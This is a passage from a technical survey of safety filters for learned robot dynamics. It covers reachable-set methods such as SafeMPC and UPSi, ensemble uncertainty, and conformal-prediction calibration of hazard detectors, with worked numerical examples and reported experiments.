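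Aleatoric and epistemic errors add up differently. In a system with $F = 1$, deviations neither grow nor shrink from step to step. Ten independent random disturbances, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.16. But a model that underestimates the wind by 0.05 at one step will probably do so at the next step too, and if this continues for ten steps, its prediction is off by 0.5. A method that treats the error from gaps in the model's data as independent noise at each step will therefore be overconfident.

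Predictive filters account for this uncertainty with reachable sets. The reachable set after $n$ steps contains every state the system could be in by then, given its current state, the planned actions, and any noise and model error that the designer's assumptions allow. A plan is safe if none of its reachable sets overlaps the failure set. Reachable sets can rarely be computed exactly, so most methods enclose each one in a simpler shape, usually an ellipsoid. The filter rejects safe plans if the ellipsoid is too large, and loses its safety guarantee if the ellipsoid doesn't contain the whole reachable set.

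### Gaussian processes and ellipsoids

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) showed how to improve a policy while using a Gaussian-process model of the dynamics to certify that the controlled system remains stable. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm named SafeMPC to check individual actions instead of whole policies.

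SafeMPC splits the dynamics into a prior model $h$, such as simplified equations of motion, and an unknown error $g$, which a Gaussian process learns:

$$
s_{t+1} = h(s_t,a_t) + g(s_t,a_t)
$$

If the engineer knows a bound on the norm of $g$, the error bar $\beta\sigma$ covers $g$ for all states and actions at once with probability $1-\delta$. (This is the same bound that nobody knows how to obtain for SafeOpt.) To get from one ellipsoid to the next, SafeMPC

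1. approximates $h$ by a linear function around the ellipsoid's centre and transforms the ellipsoid accordingly;
2. adds the Gaussian process's error bar at the centre;
3. adds an allowance for the curvature of $h$ and for how much $g$ can vary across the ellipsoid;
4. encloses the sum in a new ellipsoid.

Because the error bar holds everywhere at once, the probability that every ellipsoid in the chain contains the true state is at least $1-\delta$, however long the chain is. The ellipsoids still grow, so Koller and colleagues plan with feedback controllers, which slow this growth by pulling deviations back towards the centre.

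A plan of finite length does not guarantee that the system stays safe after the plan ends. SafeMPC therefore requires a fallback policy that can keep the system in a small safe region forever, such as a controller that holds a slow car in the middle of its lane. The last ellipsoid of every plan must lie inside this region. SafeMPC executes only the first action of each plan and then plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the old one into the safe region, where the fallback policy takes over. Koller and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the safe region and follows this scheme satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

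SafeMPC was tested on a simulated upright pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction. After 25 initial measurements inside the safe region, SafeMPC took 300 more, each time looking for the most uncertain state from which it could still plan a safe return. With one-step plans, it could go only one step outside the region and soon stopped learning much. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was so large that it was hard to fit into the safe region, and exploration slowed down. Looking further ahead can make a filter more restrictive, at least until it has enough data to keep the ellipsoids small.

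As in the SafeOpt experiments, Koller and colleagues set $\beta$ to a constant, here 2, so the theorem does not cover these tests.

### Checking the error bound in flight

If the bound might be wrong, a filter can at least check it against new measurements. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tested such a check on small drones in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. A simple equation describes the drone's vertical motion, and a Gaussian process learns the remaining force $d(s)$, which depends on the drone's height and speed. They use the Gaussian process to compute an interval $\hat D(s)$ that contains $d(s)$ with 95% probability at each state.

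They then calculate the safety value as a game against an opponent who always chooses the most harmful disturbance in $\hat D(s)$. This calculation takes seconds or minutes, so the drone has to fly for a while with a value based on old data. In the meantime, the filter keeps updating the Gaussian process and calculates

$$
\lambda(s) = \Pr\big[\,d(s) \in \hat D(s) \,\big|\, \text{all measurements so far}\,\big]
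$$

If $\lambda$ falls below a chosen threshold, the fallback policy takes over, even if the safety value is still positive.

Between full updates, a surprising measured value affects only the Gaussian process's mean, and the check detects that shift. Right after a full update, $\lambda$ is 0.95. If the width stays the same, $\lambda$ falls to 0.83 when new measurements move the mean by one standard deviation, and to 0.48 when they move it by two.

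Fisac and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $\lambda(s)$, the fallback policy can keep the safety value from falling at the current state. They also derive a stronger guarantee that goes beyond the current state but does not require the interval to be correct everywhere. To reach the failure set, the drone must cross every level of the safety value between its present one and zero. If the interval is correct at all states on one of these levels, the fallback policy can keep the drone from crossing that level. But to find the probability that the interval is correct across a whole level, the filter would have to check many states jointly, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25, so the experiments used the local check.

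In one flight, a drone fitted its first Gaussian process to only 10 seconds of data, so the calculated safe region was too large. Soon the measured forces approached the edge of the interval, and the filter repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, a better model gave a smaller safe region, and the drone could follow its planned path again. In another flight, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not account for. The drone struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it the drone detected the discrepancy near the floor and avoided the affected area for the rest of the flight.

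The check needs some evidence before it can react, so the drone has to enter the edge of the disturbed area first. In this test the fan's effect grew gradually towards the floor, which gave the filter time to respond. The safety value in these flights also depended on only two variables, height and vertical speed.

### The average model and the worst plausible model

Researchers in reinforcement learning have applied Bayesian world models to larger problems, but usually with a weaker definition of safety. They assign a cost to undesirable events and require the expected total cost of an episode to stay within a budget $d$:

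$$
J_c(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d
$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ the dynamics. Because the cost is an average, a policy can meet the budget and still crash in some episodes. These methods train the task policy to be safe and do not put a filter around it. They matter here because they face the same question as a filter, namely which of the plausible models to check the constraint against.

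The simplest choice is the posterior mean, but this can be badly misleading. Suppose a car is driving towards a gap between two stacks of tyres. Half of the plausible models predict that it will drift to the left and hit one stack, and the other half that it will drift to the right and hit the other. The mean model predicts that the car will pass safely through the middle, which none of the plausible models does. A cautious planner instead requires that the policy stay within the budget under the worst plausible model:

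$$
\max_{f \in \mathcal F} J_c(\pi,f) \le d
$$

where $\mathcal F$ contains all dynamics within the error bars.

LAMBDA, the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), brought this idea to latent states. It encodes recorded observations, generates sequences from them with the world model, and estimates separate values for the reward and each cost before updating the policy. In *ActSafe* (2024), As, Sukhija and colleagues present an algorithm that treats uncertainty about the dynamics optimistically when choosing what to explore and pessimistically when checking the safety constraint. They prove that it remains safe while learning if the dynamics and constraints are regular enough, and they offer a practical variant for control from images.

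The maximum over all plausible dynamics is generally impossible to compute. LAMBDA and ActSafe approximate it with heuristics and so lose the theoretical guarantee, according to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Vignola and colleagues instead use a finite number of sampled models. They draw $M$ functions from the Gaussian process before any training, clip each one to the error bars as data come in, and require the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget under every sampled function.

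This works if at least one of the samples is close to the true dynamics. For that to hold with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$
M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\Big(1-e^{-n\left(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)\right)}\Big)}
$$

samples, where $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ is the bound on the norm, $\zeta$ is how close the sample has to be, and $\phi(\zeta)$ is a positive number that grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. Even if $\phi$ were zero, a system with one state variable and $B = 2$ would need 32 samples for a confidence of 99%. With four state variables it would need about 13,700, and with one variable and $B = 10$ more than $10^{22}$. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice. A tester who uses fewer no longer has the guarantee.

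The budget reduction also grows with how far ahead the model has to predict. It is proportional to $\zeta$ and to the square of the episode's length, so if an episode is twice as long, the nearest sample has to be four times as close to the truth to keep the reduction the same.

Vignola and colleagues compared their method with one that checks the constraint only on the mean model, using simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. Over five runs per task, the policy stayed within its budget in every episode when trained with the sampled models, while using the mean model led to violations in both tasks. The researchers then replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and tested it on a remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tyres. The policy updated the car's controls 60 times per second, using 45 numbers that described its recent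 states. Averaging the ensemble's cost estimates led to more damaging collisions during training than applying the constraint to every member. The proof applies only to Gaussian processes, so it does not cover the ensemble used on the car.

### UPSi: an ensemble with a test of certainty

Neural networks can learn from far more data than a Gaussian process, but they do not by default estimate how uncertain their predictions are. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024), which describes the filter XMPSC, and later work therefore used ensembles. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues argue that the XMPSC paper overlooks a basic danger. A filter that searches for plans the model predicts to be safe will tend to find ones where the prediction is wrong. Their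 filter, UPSi, searches only among plans for which the model has enough data.

UPSi uses a probabilistic ensemble, a set of $E$ neural networks that learn separately from the same transitions. Each network $i$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ for the next state and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for the noise around it. For a single state variable, UPSi combines these predictions as follows:

$$
\bar\sigma^2 = \Big(\frac1E\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad
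\bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2\,\frac1E\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad
\hat\sigma^2 = \frac1E\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2
$$

The aleatoric variance $\bar\sigma^2$ is an average of the members' noise estimates. The combined prediction $\bar\mu$ gives more weight to members that predict less noise. The epistemic variance $\hat\sigma^2$ is the ensemble disagreement, the spread of the members' means. The certainty ratio is the aleatoric share of the total variance:

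$$
G = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\hat\sigma^2}
$$

The ratio $G$ is close to 1 when the ensemble members agree and approaches 0 when they disagree widely. With several state variables, UPSi uses matrices instead of single variances and averages the ratio over the variables. It treats the model as certain about a state and action if $G$ is at least a threshold $\xi$.

Suppose five ensemble members each estimate a noise variance of 0.04 and predict 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.05 and 0.95. Their mean is 1.0, and their epistemic variance, the average squared deviation from that mean, is 0.005. The ratio of noise variance to total variance is $0.04/0.045 = 0.89$. If they predict 0.2, 1.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6 instead, the mean is still 1.0, but the epistemic variance is 0.32 and the ratio is $0.04/0.36 = 0.11$. A filter that used only the mean would treat the two cases alike. UPSi would accept the first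 set and reject the second with $\xi = 0.7$, and would reject both with $\xi = 0.9$.

Because $G$ is a ratio, the disagreement allowed at a given threshold depends on the noise. At $\xi = 0.9$, the epistemic variance can be up to one ninth of the aleatoric variance. If the members in the second case had estimated a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.04, the ratio would have been 0.76, and the same predictions would have passed a threshold of 0.7. Overestimating the noise therefore makes an ensemble appear more certain than it should.

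### How UPSi plans

UPSi carries only the aleatoric variance forward from step to step and uses the epistemic variance to restrict where it may plan, which rules out plans through unfamiliar states. SafeMPC instead adds the model's epistemic uncertainty to the ellipsoid at every step, so a plan through unfamiliar states produces large ellipsoids.

Its ellipsoids start as a single point, the current state, and grow along the predicted path. In one dimension, an ellipsoid is an interval around the predicted state, and its half-width $r_n$ follows

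$$
r_{n+1} = |F|\,r_n + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar\sigma + e_n
$$

$F$ is again the factor by which the system, including any feedback, multiplies a deviation. $\epsilon$ limits how large the noise can be relative to its variance, and $e_n$, which grows with the size of the ellipsoid, covers the error from approximating the dynamics by a linear function.

At each time step, UPSi looks for the sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the task policy proposed, under these conditions:

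- Every ellipsoid lies within the safe states, and every action within the system's physical limits.
- The model is certain about every state in the ellipsoids, combined with the action the system would take there.
- The last ellipsoid lies in the terminal set, a region in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

UPSi executes the first action of the sequence and repeats the process from the new state. If the proposed action already meets the conditions, UPSi leaves it unchanged.

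The terminal set starts as the region where an initial controller collected the training data. A plan that satisfies all the conditions leads back to this set, so the states along the plan can be added to it for later episodes. New data also make the model certain about more states. The filter can therefore let the task policy explore further over time, much as SafeOpt enlarges its safe set, provided that it starts with a controller that already works in some region.

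Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every state the real system could reach under the plan. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded, that the ensemble does not underestimate it, and that there are known limits to how quickly the dynamics and the noise change between states. Its most important assumption is that the model's bias is negligible wherever the certainty ratio exceeds the threshold, meaning that where the members agree, their combined prediction equals the true expected next state. Frauenknecht and colleagues write that this typically holds if the networks are large enough, but networks trained on the same data can share an error and so agree on a wrong prediction.

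This assumption plays the same role as the norm bound for a Gaussian process. It is also hard to verify, because measuring the bias requires data from the states in question.

Frauenknecht and colleagues need two further assumptions to guarantee that UPSi can always find another plan. The terminal controller must keep the ellipsoids from growing too large inside the terminal set, and a plan calculated one step later must never have larger ellipsoids than the plan it continues.

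### Tests against XMPSC

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the ellipsoids on a simulated cart with a pole. They trained five networks on 30,000 runs and simulated the real system 100,000 times from one starting state. The ellipsoids consistently enclosed the simulated paths. They supplied the true limits on the noise and the dynamics and assumed that the model was certain, so the result supports the calculation of the ellipsoids but provides little evidence about the assumption on bias.

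They then added UPSi to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and compared it with XMPSC in three simulated tasks, with 8 random seeds each. Pendulum has two state variables, and the task policy must swing the pendulum up without entering a forbidden range of angles. Cartpole has four state variables, and the cart must move one metre to the side while its pole stays within 24 degrees of upright. Drone has twelve state variables and four rotor commands, and the drone must climb half a metre without tilting more than 10 degrees.

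UPSi led to fewer constraint violations than XMPSC during training, especially in Cartpole and Drone, and the final task policies performed about as well as those trained without a filter. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the gap is larger in these two tasks because a model of more variables has more errors to exploit. The next table gives three other measures, with ranges from the lowest to the highest value they report.

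| Task | Filter | Steps without a feasible plan, training | Share of actions changed, evaluation | Computing time per decision, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | UPSi | 11 (0.04%) | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Pendulum | XMPSC | 142 (0.56%) | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Cartpole | UPSi | 382 (0.75%) | 46–96% | 0.27–1.68 s |
| Cartpole | XMPSC | 3,660 (7.15%) | 0–80% | 0.41–9.05 s |
| Drone | UPSi | 430 (0.42%) | 81–100% | 10.0–25.8 s |
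| Drone | XMPSC | 664 (0.65%) | 0–39% | 4.7–37.2 s |

UPSi found a plan more often than XMPSC even though it placed an extra condition on its plans. It also intervened more. In Drone it changed at least four out of five actions, although many of these changes may have been small, since UPSi looks for the nearest acceptable action. Both UPSi and a typical XMPSC search took ten seconds or more per decision in Drone, which is too slow to control a drone in flight. UPSi was fast enough for real-time control only in Pendulum, where it made up to 25 decisions per second.

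The version of UPSi in these tests does not have the formal guarantee, because Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified it in several ways that break the proof:

- They replaced the rule for growing the ellipsoids with one that adds variances, as if the noise at different steps partly cancelled, and dropped the allowance for linear approximation. With $F=1$, $\bar\sigma = 0.2$ and a 95% interval, the half-width after ten steps is 1.24 under this rule and 3.92 under the rigorous one.
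- They scaled the ellipsoids to contain 95% of the predicted distribution in Cartpole, 70% in Pendulum and only 40% in Drone.
- They required the model to be certain only along the predicted path, not throughout the ellipsoids, and planned without feedback.
- They allowed plans to violate the constraints at a heavy penalty, and estimated the terminal set from past solutions with a method whose caution, they write, someone has to check by hand.

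If UPSi finds no new plan, it continues with the previous one. When that plan runs out, the simplified version executes the task policy's action unfiltered, because the initial controller may not work everywhere in the enlarged terminal set.

The experiments show that a certainty test can make an ensemble filter safer in practice, but they do not test the guarantee. The thresholds for the certainty ratio, 0.9 in Pendulum and Drone and 0.7 in Cartpole, were the settings that worked best in a search, and neither corresponds to a known rate of missed hazards.

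## What does conformal prediction add to a safety score, and what does it promise?

An engineer can calculate a threshold by conformal prediction, whereas Frauenknecht and colleagues searched for one that worked well for UPSi. The engineer first chooses an acceptable error rate, then derives the threshold from recorded cases whose outcomes are known. The method assumes only that new cases are of the same kind as the recorded ones, so it needs no norm bound and the model need not be accurate.

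### A threshold from ranks

Conformal prediction uses a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a prediction fits an observation. A simple score is the size of the error. If a world model predicts that a robot will pass 1.2 metres from a wall and the real distance is 0.9 metres, the score is 0.3. In split conformal prediction, the most common version, engineers divide their data in two. They use one part to train the model and fix the score function, and the other part, the calibration set, to calculate the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$.

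Now a new case arrives, whose score $S_{n+1}$ nobody can calculate until the outcome is known. Suppose that the $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$ scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. If there are no ties, it follows that

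$$
\Pr\big[S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}\big] = \frac{k}{n+1}
$$

where $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score. To keep the error rate at or below $\alpha$, the engineer sets the threshold at $S_{(k)}$ with

$$
k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil
$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 5%, $k$ is $0.95 \times 100 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new score exceeds it only if it is among the five largest of 100, which has a probability of exactly 5%. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 metres, the true distance to the wall will lie within 0.4 metres of the predicted one with a probability of 95%.

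Since the derivation uses only ranks, it works for any model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates stress in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data very badly. Such a model makes large errors, which lead to a high threshold and a wide interval. But the score function has to be fixed before calibration. If an engineer calibrates two models on the same data and keeps the one with the smaller errors there, the guarantee no longer holds.

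### The luck of the draw

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer could have drawn. The one actually drawn may happen to contain few difficult cases, and the threshold will then be too low. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the coverage that results, which is the share of future cases at or below the threshold:

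$$
\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k)
$$

When $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ is a whole number, coverage across calibration sets has mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. With 99 calibration cases and a target error rate of 5%, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. Coverage falls below 95% for 44% of calibration sets and below 90% for about 2.5% of them. An engineer who wants more certainty can set the threshold at the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th, which reduces the chance that coverage falls below 95% to 4%.

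The formula for $k$ also sets a minimum number of calibration cases. If $\alpha$ is less than $1/(n+1)$, $k$ is larger than $n$, and no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold. The method then gives an infinite threshold, which is valid but useless. A finite threshold requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ cases, which is 19 for an error rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates its detectors at 5% with exactly this minimum, 19 successful runs of each task. The threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, so a single unusual run can determine it. Coverage has a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points across calibration sets, and for about one set in seven, the detector will raise a false alarm in more than 10% of successful runs.

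### One score per trajectory

The time steps of one trajectory are not exchangeable, so a robot that records thousands of them in an hour may still not have 999 exchangeable cases. A drone that is close to a wall at one step is still close to it at the next, so high scores come in clusters that shuffling would break up. A hundred steps from one flight may contain little more information than a single step.

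The usual solution is to treat the whole trajectory as one case with one score. If every run starts under conditions drawn independently from the same distribution, the runs are exchangeable, even if the steps within each run depend strongly on each other. If the world or the policy changes after calibration, new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the scores within each run and keeps the highest. If the threshold is the 95th smallest of 99 such maxima, a new run of the same kind has a 5% chance of exceeding it at least once. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly bounds the chance of any false alarm during a successful run. A threshold with a 5% error rate per time step would give a far weaker guarantee. If the steps were independent, it would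 raise at least one false alarm in 99.4% of 100-step runs.

A threshold based on maxima can be too high for parts of a task where the score is usually low. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach simple but conservative. It also uses a threshold that varies during the run, as does *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025). *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) instead gets one score per trajectory by picking one of its states at random. The guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen moment, and errors can still add up over a run.

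### Missed hazards or false alarms

The guarantee applies only to new cases of the same kind as those in the calibration set, so the choice of calibration cases determines which error it limits. Calibrating on unsafe cases limits the share of hazards that a filter misses, while calibrating on safe or familiar cases limits the share of those cases that it wrongly rejects.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used unsafe cases to calibrate a warning system for drivers. The system predicts where other road users will go and calculates how close they will come to the car, giving more weight to road users in the car's direction of travel. A situation is unsafe if the true distance falls below a set limit. The system compares each new predicted distance with those it predicted for past situations that proved unsafe. With 59 such cases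 and a permitted miss rate of 5%, it gives no warning only if the new distance is larger than at least 57 of them. If the new situation is also unsafe, its predicted distance is equally likely to take any of the 60 ranks. The system gives no warning for the top three, so the chance that it misses the hazard is 3 in 60, or 5%.

They tested the system on 952 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, from Boston and Singapore. They sampled one trajectory per scene because trajectories within a scene depend on each other. With 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration, the miss rate stayed within one or two percentage points of the target, and the system raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. They also calibrated a network that predicts whether a robot gripper will lift an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of the grasps that would fail and rejected 11% of those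 that would succeed. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% of the failing grasps and rejected 4% of the successful ones.

The safe cases do not affect this threshold, so hazards can be more common in the calibration set than in use. Engineers can therefore deliberately collect hazardous cases, provided these resemble the ones the system will encounter.

Luo and colleagues say that the number of cases they need grows with $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted miss rate, whereas standard statistical guarantees need a number that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. By the formula they give for standard guarantees, showing with 95% confidence that a warning system misses at most 5% of hazards takes about 600 unsafe cases, even if it misses none of them. This formula overstates the gap, because an exact binomial calculation, the kind that Lin and Bansal (2023) use in *Verification of Neural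 Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, requires only 59 cases without a miss. That is still more than the 19 cases Luo and colleagues need, because the guarantee is stronger. With 19 cases, the miss rate is at most 5% on average over calibration sets, while with 59 it is at most 5% for 95% of them.

Under the conformal guarantee, each hazard has at most a 5% chance of going undetected, but one miss can make the next more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one such hazard, but more to a company with a large fleet.

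*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies the same idea to a latent safety filter. It takes the action sequence that led to a spill in each unsafe run and gives it a high score if the world model assigned it a low probability of failure. The resulting threshold limits the share of spill-causing actions that the filter accepts.

Calibrating a detector on successful runs, like the one for surgical robots, requires no recorded failures. But the guarantee does not limit missed failures, and a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Engineers have to measure separately how well the detector catches failures, which took 320 failed runs for the surgical robots. Similarly, a threshold on epistemic uncertainty set using familiar data limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but not how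 many unfamiliar transitions it accepts.

### Checking a learned safety value by simulation

Generating unsafe cases in simulation takes only computing time. Lin and Bansal use simulation to check learned safety values for systems with too many variables for a grid. Their main example has three Dubins cars that must not collide, with nine state variables in total. A neural network has learned the safety value and a fallback policy, and they ask how far to trust the region where the learned value is above a chosen level.

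They draw $N$ random states from that region, simulate the fallback policy from each, and count the number $k$ of simulations that end in a collision. Each state gives one score, the smallest margin met during its simulation. With confidence $1-\beta$, the unsafe share of the region is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$
\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta
$$

They derive this condition twice, once from conformal prediction and once from scenario optimisation, a control engineering method for constraints that must hold in most random cases. They also prove that split conformal prediction in general reduces to a scenario optimisation problem.

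In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations ended in a collision, which implies with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe. With so many samples, requiring more confidence lowers the guaranteed share only slightly, to 99.974% at $\beta = 10^{-16}$.

An earlier method by Lin and Bansal could certify only regions in which no simulation failed. Allowing some failures raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe share fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. The permitted unsafe share therefore grew 26-fold, from 1 state in 100,000 to 26, though Lin and Bansal describe the change as a small decrease in safety.

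If the learned value is poor, the certified region can be small or empty. Lin and Bansal therefore retrained the network on simulation outcomes and repeated the check, requiring at least 99.99% of the region to be safe. For the cars, the certified volume grew only from 0.782 to 0.80. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, it grew from zero to 0.19.

These percentages depend on the simulator and on how the states were sampled. If the real cars respond more slowly than the simulated ones, the true share of unsafe states may be higher. The unsafe states may also be concentrated in one type of situation, and cars that often get into it would fail more often than average. Retraining changed the region most in states where one car is between the other two, and Lin and Bansal suspect that safety was harder to model there with the original network.

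### Learning what people consider unsafe

Some hazards are easier to recognise than to define. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a policy and stop each run as soon as it looks unsafe. They call the last state of a stopped run an error state. Their warning system raises an alert whenever the robot comes within a distance $r$ of any recorded error state.

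They have only a few dozen error states, too few to set some aside for calibration, so they measure the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbour among the others. They set $r$ to the $k$-th smallest of these distances, with $k$ from the same formula as before. For 25 error states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, that is the 21st smallest. They prove that the guarantee holds even though the same states define the unsafe region and set its size. In practice they also subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

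The guarantee for single error states extends to whole runs, even though the system checks every time step. An unsafe run ends at its error state, so the system can miss the whole run only if it raises no alert at that state, and the chance of this is at most the permitted miss rate. The alert may come as late as when the person would have stopped the run, so the labels need to be conservative to give the robot time to react.

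In one experiment, a simulated drone flew towards a goal among obstacles that its policy did not know about, and crashed in 52% of runs. The researchers calibrated the system on 25 unsafe runs and repeated this 20 times with fresh data. Crashes without an alert stayed within the limit. In a second experiment, a drone had to fly through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 of them. The system compared images by compressing each to a list of numbers, and the team tried four compression methods. All four kept the average miss rate within the limit, but false alarms varied. A simple linear method did better than CLIP, a network that others had trained on a large dataset.

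Feldman and colleagues then added a fallback policy that steers the drone back towards a recorded safe flight when its plan would enter the suspected unsafe region. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, crashes among the obstacles fell from 52% to 14% of 50 runs. If missed alerts were the only cause of crashes, the expected rate would be at most a tenth of 52%, or 5.2%. The guarantee covers only the alerts, and a crash after an alert is a failure of the fallback policy. Over a larger set of runs, the crash rate came close to the expected limit. When they instead barred the original policy from entering the region, the drone crashed in 32% of runs, because the changed policy made its errors in new places.

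For a test on a real drone, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them for reasons such as the drone flying too low over a table or through a ladder. The drone then made 30 real flights with the fallback policy. It flew higher over the table and around the ladder, unlike the original policy in simulation.

### An average over cases

Mootz and colleagues' comparison of three latent safety filters shows how much an average can hide. In their simulation, a ball must roll through a maze without touching the walls or a block that changes position between episodes. The filters get the ball's position and speed from sensors but can detect the block only through a camera. The researchers took one hazard from each of 598 episodes and allowed a miss rate of 2%. Here a low score means an action looks safe, so they set the threshold at the 11th smallest score.

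| Latent state used by the filter | All hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| World model's, trained with safety labels as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

All three filters miss about 2% of hazards overall, and the two rates slightly above the target are within two standard errors of it. But the first filter misses more than one in seven of the hazards caused by the block, because its latent state does not record where the block is. Its overall rate stays low because wall hazards are much more common and it detects nearly all of them.

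A filter with the same guarantee at every individual state would avoid this problem, but no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha$ at every value of a continuous input, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals must be infinitely wide with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A robot's exact state has almost certainly never occurred in the calibration data, so the system could behave quite differently there without the data showing it. SafeOpt can guarantee safety at individual points because it assumes a limit on how quickly safety can change between them. Conformal prediction doesn't make that assumption, so its guarantee holds only on average.

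An intermediate solution is to divide the cases into a few groups and calibrate a threshold for each. The guarantee then holds within every group, but each group needs its own minimum number of cases. Ten types of obstacle and a miss rate of 0.1% would require at least 9,990 recorded hazards. Calibrating by group also does not help a filter distinguish situations that its encoder maps to the same latent state.

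Stricter targets generally make the filter refuse more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the permitted miss rate from 2% to 0.2%, the share refused rose from 30% to 67% with the world model's own latent state, and from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder.

An operator may also want to know what fraction of the accepted actions are hazards. A limit on missed hazards does not determine this fraction, because it also depends on how many of the proposed actions are hazards. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 grasps, of which 100 would fail. At the rates Luo and colleagues measured, a filter that misses 5% of hazards and rejects 11% of good grasps accepts 5 bad grasps and 801 good ones, so 0.6% of the accepted grasps fail. If 500 of the 1,000 would fail, the filter accepts 25 bad grasps and 445 good ones, so 5.3% of the accepted grasps fail, even though the miss rate is still 5%.

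The result also depends on how well the score separates safe actions from unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues replaced the grasping network's prediction with random numbers and calibrated again. The miss rate stayed within its bound, but the system rejected 90 to 95% of good grasps. In the example with 100 bad grasps, a random score with a 5% miss rate would accept 5 bad grasps and 45 good ones. One in ten accepted grasps would fail, the same rate as without a filter.

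## How does a filter that works from camera images use an uncertainty threshold, and what does its caution cost?

A latent safety filter that relies on every prediction of its world model can approve a drive into an obstacle, as with the Dubins car that seemed to vanish from the rectangle. Seo and colleagues address this with UNISafe, a filter that measures how much an ensemble disagrees about each transition and uses conformal prediction to set a limit on that disagreement. When it learns the safety value, it counts every transition above the limit as a failure. This makes the filter safer where training data are sparse, but it also slows the robot down and leaves some tasks unfinished, because many of the unfamiliar actions it rejects are harmless.

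### Disagreement between latent predictions

UNISafe leaves the trained world model unchanged and adds an ensemble of small neural networks, ten for the Dubins car and five for the robot arms. The networks learn from the same recorded transitions but start from different random weights. Given a latent state $z$ and an action $a$, network $k$ predicts a normal distribution $p_k$ for the next latent state. The networks learn to make similar predictions where training data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ where data are scarce.

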